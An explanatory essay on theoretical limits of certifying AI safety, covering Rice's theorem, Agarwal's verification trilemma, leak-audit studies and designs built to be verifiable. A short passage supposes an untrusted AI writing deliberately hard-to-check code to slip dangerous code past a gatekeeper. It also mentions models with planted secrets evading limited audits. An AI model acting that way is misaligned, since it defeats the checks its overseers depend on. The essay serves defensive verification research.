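A gatekeeper that accepts only programs proven safe will never accept every safe one, however good AI becomes at writing proofs. This follows from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. Several recent papers use Rice's theorem and related results to argue for the much stronger claim that nobody can certify advanced AI in general.

### Rice's theorem

Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

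*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved when Pérez-Acle wrote. They had found no exception below 4 × 10^18, so running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but this does not show that the program is safe.

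A proof of the conjecture would show that this program is safe, but no checker can judge every program correctly. Suppose one could. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The verdict would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

People can still certify particular programs, such as one that prints a single word and stops. They can also run any program and will eventually catch it if it opens the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no similar method can confirm every program that never opens the safe. For any sound set of rules n bits long, there is such a program of about n bits that the rules cannot certify. Longer sets of rules can certify more programs.

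### Models with a fixed context length

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited time and memory. As Agarwal acknowledges, it does not strictly apply to a language model with a fixed context length and finite precision. Such a model can read only a limited number of tokens and compute only a limited set of values, so someone could in principle check its output on every possible input, though nobody can run a model on 10^4699 inputs.

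Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker that is always right must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them. Suppose every program has to stop within an hour. A program could again run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that finished with time to spare would be wrong about that program. Running a program can take a very long time, since one with only 100 bits of memory can run for about 10^30 steps before it has to repeat an earlier state.

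Transformers have similar limits. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether any text would make a given transformer classifier return a given answer. No algorithm can always decide this for idealised models that can read texts of any length. Limiting the length makes the question decidable, but it is still NP-hard. Fixing the model's numerical precision instead also makes it decidable, but no fast algorithm can settle every case.

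Comparing two models can be even harder. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that checking whether two simplified transformers always agree can take memory that grows exponentially with their size. This is one reason to certify a circuit's agreement with its network over only a small region of inputs.

An AI agent may be closer than a single transformer to the programs Rice's theorem covers. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single finite-precision transformer cannot carry out every possible computation, but that an agent with external memory and simple tools can. Rice's theorem therefore applies to an idealised agent with unlimited memory. A real agent has finite memory, but it may have far too many possible states for anyone to check them all.

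### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no procedure can be sound, complete and fast for every AI system over an unrestricted set of inputs. A procedure can have any two of these properties. Exact verifiers are sound and complete but slow, interval bounds are sound and fast but incomplete, and a procedure that certifies everything is complete and fast but unsound.

Agarwal illustrates the argument with a very simple system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the range, so its threshold must be at most 0.05. For example, a system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned because it outputs 1 for 96% of the range, but one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, because it outputs 1 for only 94%.

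These two systems differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no inputs in that interval gets the same outputs from both, so it must give both the same verdict. It is unsound if it certifies both and incomplete if it refuses both.

More queries narrow the gaps, but n queries always leave at least one gap 1/(n + 1) wide or wider, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems might fall inside it. For example, a verifier that tries only 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same nine answers from every system with a threshold below 0.1. If some of those systems are misaligned, a sound verifier has to refuse all of them, including the aligned ones.

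### Reading the threshold

Agarwal presents the trilemma as the result of two independent theorems. The "semantic" theorem is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be fast, because the computation is too hard. The "statistical" theorem is that a sound and fast verifier cannot be complete, because it can try too few inputs. These are different reasons for the same logical conclusion, that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once.

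The statistical reason holds only for verifiers that learn about a system by querying it. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, but the proof counts only the inputs the verifier tries. A verifier that can read the threshold needs only to compare it with 0.05, and this check is sound, complete and fast for every system in the example.

Even a verifier limited to queries can do much better than the example suggests. The standard is known to be 0.05, so the verifier can query each system at that input. Systems with lower thresholds output 1, and all others output 0. If the verifier certifies only the systems that output 1, its only mistake is refusing a system whose threshold is exactly 0.05.

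The same gap weakens the claim that the two theorems are independent. Agarwal argues that the statistical barrier would remain even if P = NP, that is, if every NP-complete problem could be solved quickly. But a verifier could then read a network's weights and quickly settle the NP-complete questions about it, without relying on samples.

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a small network, with two inputs and 32 ReLUs, that was supposed to score at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. Interval bounds certified up to 49% of the square but failed at 64% and above, which Agarwal attributes to the statistical theorem. But interval bounds are calculated from the weights, without any queries. The bounds may have been too loose, or the network may not have the property, since its accuracy on a grid of test points was only 95%. An exact method could determine whether it does, because 32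 ReLUs divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the network's output is linear on each.

### When the overseer can only ask questions

The statistical argument still matters to an outside auditor who can send prompts to a model but cannot see its weights. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that passing a set of tests shows only that a model is one of the possible models that would pass them, and some of those may behave very differently outside the tests.

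Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited audit can miss. They planted secrets in language models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In 30 cases, the model leaked its secret on at least one prompt. An auditor who tried 256 randomly chosen prompts would, on average, miss every leak in 41% of those cases. Trying all 4,096 prompts gives a definite answer, but only for those prompts and that way of running the model. In one of 48 cases, the verdict depended on whether the researchers ran the prompts in batches or one at a time.

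*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient external filter can make certain language models safe. The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that any deployed model is one of them.

### What remains for verifiers that read weights

For verifiers that read the weights, the trilemma depends on the NP-completeness of exact verification. Unless P = NP, every fast and sound verifier must fail to certify some networks that have the property.

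Feng and Stiller proved that certifying that no prompt makes a model leak a secret is co-NP-complete, even when prompt length is limited and the verifier has a full description of the model. Anyone can quickly check a leak once someone finds a prompt that causes it. But most computer scientists believe the result means that some leak-free models have no short, quickly checkable proof that they are leak-free. The result applies to models whose answers involve no randomness. When answers are random, certifying a limit on the probability of a leak can be harder still.

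All these results concern the hardest cases, which may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. For the longest programs, with 24 instructions, watching the first 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, and watching the first 32 missed 0.2%. Watching the first 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length.

An overseer cannot count on an AI system being like a random program, though. An AI trying to get dangerous code past a gatekeeper could write code that is hard to check. Training against a verifier could also favour such code. The rarity of hard cases is therefore more reassuring for ordinary software than for the output of an untrusted AI.

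### From the theorems to "not solvable"

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses these theorems to argue that even if people agreed on exactly how an AI system should behave, they could not guarantee this behaviour in open-ended use. Verification is too hard in general, as Agarwal's results suggest, and monitoring cannot reliably detect harm, as Ball and colleagues' results suggest. Training uses a finite number of examples and imperfect measures of what people want. Even very rare failures add up when millions of people use a system.

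Großmann also argues that human values are too varied and changeable to define a single target, and that individually aligned systems can cause harm together. The paper therefore recommends continuously monitoring AI's effects on society and making institutions more resilient, instead of waiting for a one-time solution.

Großmann's argument is more cautious than the paper's title suggests. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions and that worst-case theorems do not make every system hard to verify. Großmann still defends worst-case reasoning, arguing that a general guarantee must also hold in rare and difficult situations.

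That is right about inputs, but the theorems are about the most difficult systems, and developers can choose which system to build. They need only one useful AI that they can certify, not a procedure that can judge every possible AI. Großmann's claim that such certification is generally infeasible rests mostly on the weaknesses of current training methods, which are good reasons for doubt but do not prove it impossible.

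### Four replies

The impossibility results leave at least four ways to get a guarantee. Researchers can restrict the inputs it covers, accept that a verifier will refuse some good systems, use access to the weights or the training process, or build systems that are easier to verify. Most of the earlier cases combine several of these, but each depends on one or two in particular:

| Case | Main reply | How it works |
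|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an input | Restrict the inputs | The proof covers only inputs close to a given one |
| Guardrail classifiers | Restrict the inputs | The check covers only regions around known harmful prompts |
| Chatbots limited to one subject | Build for verification | The system tests every answer against a small guide model |
| Voting by separately trained models | Build for verification | Each altered training example can affect only one vote |
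| Accuracy proofs for small networks | Use the weights | An explanation of the weights makes the proof shorter |
| Certified circuits | Use the weights and restrict the inputs | A verifier compares the circuit with the network on nearly identical images |
| ARC's estimates | Use the weights and training | ARC plans to build an explanation while the network trains |
| Debate | Accept refusals | The protocol may reject true arguments that are too delicate |
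| Gatekeepers | Accept refusals | The gatekeeper blocks every plan that lacks a proof |

Anthropic's filters against weapons requests are not in the table because they have no certificate. ARC's estimates also give up soundness.

Restricting the inputs often makes verification feasible, but users may not stay within the restriction. Agarwal notes that choosing a set of inputs that matches real use can be harder than verifying the system on that set.

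Accepting refusals is common in ordinary software. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's core, which admits only programs it can prove safe. A system like this needs a checkable list that includes every program it must accept and no forbidden ones. It doesn't have to classify every program correctly.

A simple check can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a crude check on every possible program of a very simple kind. The check rejected any program that contained the forbidden operation, even in a part that never ran. It accepted 72% of the safe programs with three internal states but only 47% of those with five.

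A verifier with access to a system's weights can examine what the system would do on inputs nobody has tried, but this access does not make the computation easy. The finished weights may also be too hard to interpret, so ARC wants to watch training as well.

### Building systems to be verifiable

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should start with components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed amount of computation, so a network with any finite number of layers also finishes. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs.

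That is impractical for large inputs, so Melo and colleagues suggest adding a judge that inspects each output as the system runs. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead gives a preset answer that the judge is known to accept, so the final output always satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. But someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want, and the system may often give the preset answer when a better one was available.

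Architecture can also greatly affect how hard a model is to certify. Feng and Stiller studied simplified attention models that choose between two output tokens without randomness. A verifier can check such a model quickly if its early layers attend only to small groups of neighbouring tokens and a single attention head then attends to the whole text. Certification can become co-NP-complete when two layers attend to the whole text, even if each has only one head. Modern language models have many such layers and heads, so a design that is easy to verify might be much less capable.

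Pérez-Acle suggests changing the requirement as well as the system. Some requirements are easier to certify because a short record can prove they were met, such as a requirement that a program publish a signed statement before acting. No finite record of a program's behaviour can prove that it will never do something forbidden. However, publishing a signed statement does not make the action that follows harmless.

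Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a certificate for one finite system does not cover what that system may become. If an AI can rewrite itself without restriction, no algorithm can always predict whether it will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. Having a second general AI supervise the first does not solve the problem, because the supervisor would need a certificate too.

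This result also covers every possible system and every possible change. A gatekeeper could require a proof for each proposed change and block any change without one. It would reject some harmless improvements, but it would not have to predict the effects of every change. The gatekeeper can also be much simpler than the AI, because it only has to check the proofs.
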